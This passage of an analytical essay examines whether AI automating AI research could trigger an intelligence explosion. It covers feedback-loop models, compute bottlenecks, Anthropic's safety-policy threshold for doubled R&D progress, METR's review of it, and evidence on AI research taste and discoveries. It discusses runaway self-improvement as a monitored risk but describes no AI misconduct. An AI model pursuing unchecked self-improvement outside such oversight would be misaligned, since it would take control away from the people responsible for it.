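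In the model of idea production, if research effort normally grows by 5 per cent a year and λ is 1, progress at ten times the usual rate requires effort to jump tenfold and then grow by 63 per cent a year. After ten years, effort would be about 1,300 times today's level. AI labour has been growing much faster than 63 per cent a year, so diminishing returns alone do not refute the argument.

A shortage of experiments and equipment might keep additional research effort from producing discoveries on schedule. If these inputs have half the weight in producing discoveries, and their supply does not grow, cognitive labour would have to increase about 1.7 million-fold to have the same effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect the speedup to be uneven, with faster gains in mathematics than in drug development, where experiments are slow. The speedup they expect also begins only once AI can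 replace human researchers, and LeCun doubts that LLMs will ever be able to do that.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham's group asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement if companies added no more people or compute. Better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort finds better methods. By their calculation, this loop sustains an acceleration if

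r × u × s > 1

- r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that accompanies 1 per cent growth in research effort. They assume that both have been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1.
- u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- s is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Past models suggest that s is about 6.5.

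The condition therefore requires u to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

To estimate the true value, Cunningham's group compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to a compound gain of 9 per cent a point. The group thinks fourfold is very likely too high, and concludes that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

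This conclusion depends heavily on r. Ho's more recent best guess is that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If effort tripled over the same period, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9. But effort may also have more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each kind of research input, so the calculation cannot yet rule out either answer.

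Newer reports from staff leave the question just as open. According to The Indian Express, some staff told METR that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models are five to ten points apart, which is a guess from recent rates of progress, the reported gain grew by 7 to 15 per cent per point.

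A loop that passes the test might also stop quickly. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short spurts of progress because AI will probably help more with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, than with designing new architectures.

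In an appendix, the group considers a stricter limit, in which better methods pay off only as compute grows:

C = min(A, T) × T

In a simple model, AI capability is the quality of a company's methods multiplied by its training compute, but quality counts only up to the level of compute. If compute is 100, improving the methods from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving them further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the company then doubles its compute to 200, capability rises to 40,000, because it can now use more of what its researchers have found. In this model, a million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon stop making progress.

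The group built the model to reflect Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The group presents the formula as an extreme case. It also offers another explanation for the finding, that developers may have found methods suited to large amounts of compute because they kept getting more of it. If so, researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for, and find, methods that suit it.

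Ramez Naam is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the 9 and 15 per cent in Cunningham's calculation differ by a factor of less than two. Both estimates are rough and predate METR's November report on Anthropic. Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

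His follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, disputes the idea that having more agents can make up for a lack of ability. He argues that running many AI agents in parallel solves many problems faster but does little to help them solve harder ones, and that the gains shrink quickly as the number of agents grows. In the standard model, this would mean a low λ for AI labour. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

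Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the rest of the debate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to overcome this. He calculates that an automated researcher, working nonstop at about ten times a person's speed, would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week. He also thinks AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years because a program could check their answers.

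### What the companies measure

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude does this work under human supervision. According to Naam, the company's chart showed Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90 per cent of the work and completing none of it autonomously.

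AI's share of the work does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 per cent of a fixed set of tasks instantly and people did the rest as before, the work would get done only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would have to come mostly from AI helping with work that people still lead, or from new work that nobody would have done otherwise.

Anthropic measures the pace of progress separately because its safety policy includes a threshold for a doubling of that pace. Zinner (2026) explains the definition in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an article he wrote with a bot. A doubling means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. In the policy, Anthropic distinguishes this from a doubling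 of researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's position on this threshold changed within three months. In its August risk report, it wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, though it thought AI had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it stated in a filing to investors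 that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders cannot check that expectation because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and that analysis would help most in choosing between Cunningham's models.

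OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that its models worked unaided with 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes. His extrapolation from benchmarks suggested about four hours. He expected some gap, because real research tasks differ from benchmark tasks, but not a 16-fold one.

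### Known kinds of research and new paradigms

These measures mostly concern research with a goal that someone has already set. Finding a new paradigm also involves choosing which question to work on and recognising a good answer. AI may be improving at these abilities at different rates. If so, a large increase in research effort might greatly speed up ordinary progress but hardly shorten the wait for the discovery that LeCun or Sutskever thinks is missing.

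Cunningham and colleagues cite mixed evidence on these abilities. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in 2025 that language models' ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with people's. But in 2026 Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in carrying out the work and in taste, the judgement of what is worth pursuing. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on 64 per cent of research decisions in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. A high rating does not prove that an idea works, and a model could make good decisions within a project without being able to find a new paradigm.

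Some early claims about AI discoveries in mathematics needed correcting. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which remain open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing ones in published papers. By early 2026 AI systems had produced new proofs for some Erdős problems, and mathematicians had checked several with proof-verification software. Terence Tao, who helped track these results, cautioned that many of the problems were relatively easy and had received little attention.

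That caution would not apply to the proof OpenAI reported in September 2026, which settles whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and many able people had worked on it for decades. If the proof is correct, AI can produce ideas that experts could not, and it is hard to argue that LLMs only carry out known kinds of research.

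But mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, and they can check a proposed proof without building anything. Patel thinks AI research can be checked in the same way. Much of it can, since a program can measure whether a change to a small model reduces its error. This was only partly true of the Transformer, because much of its advantage appears only in large models. An AI researcher looking for the Transformer's successor might propose it within a week but need large experiments to tell it from many other ideas that work equally well on small models. The wait would depend on how many of those experiments a company can run, and more AI researchers would shorten it only if they got better at choosing which ones to try.

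Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI might speed up measurable progress while remaining poor at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new surroundings. They add that measurable progress could lead to such breakthroughs. A system that works only on raising benchmark scores might come across a method that learns from few examples and keeps updating its parameters in use, which is close to what Sutskever thinks is missing.
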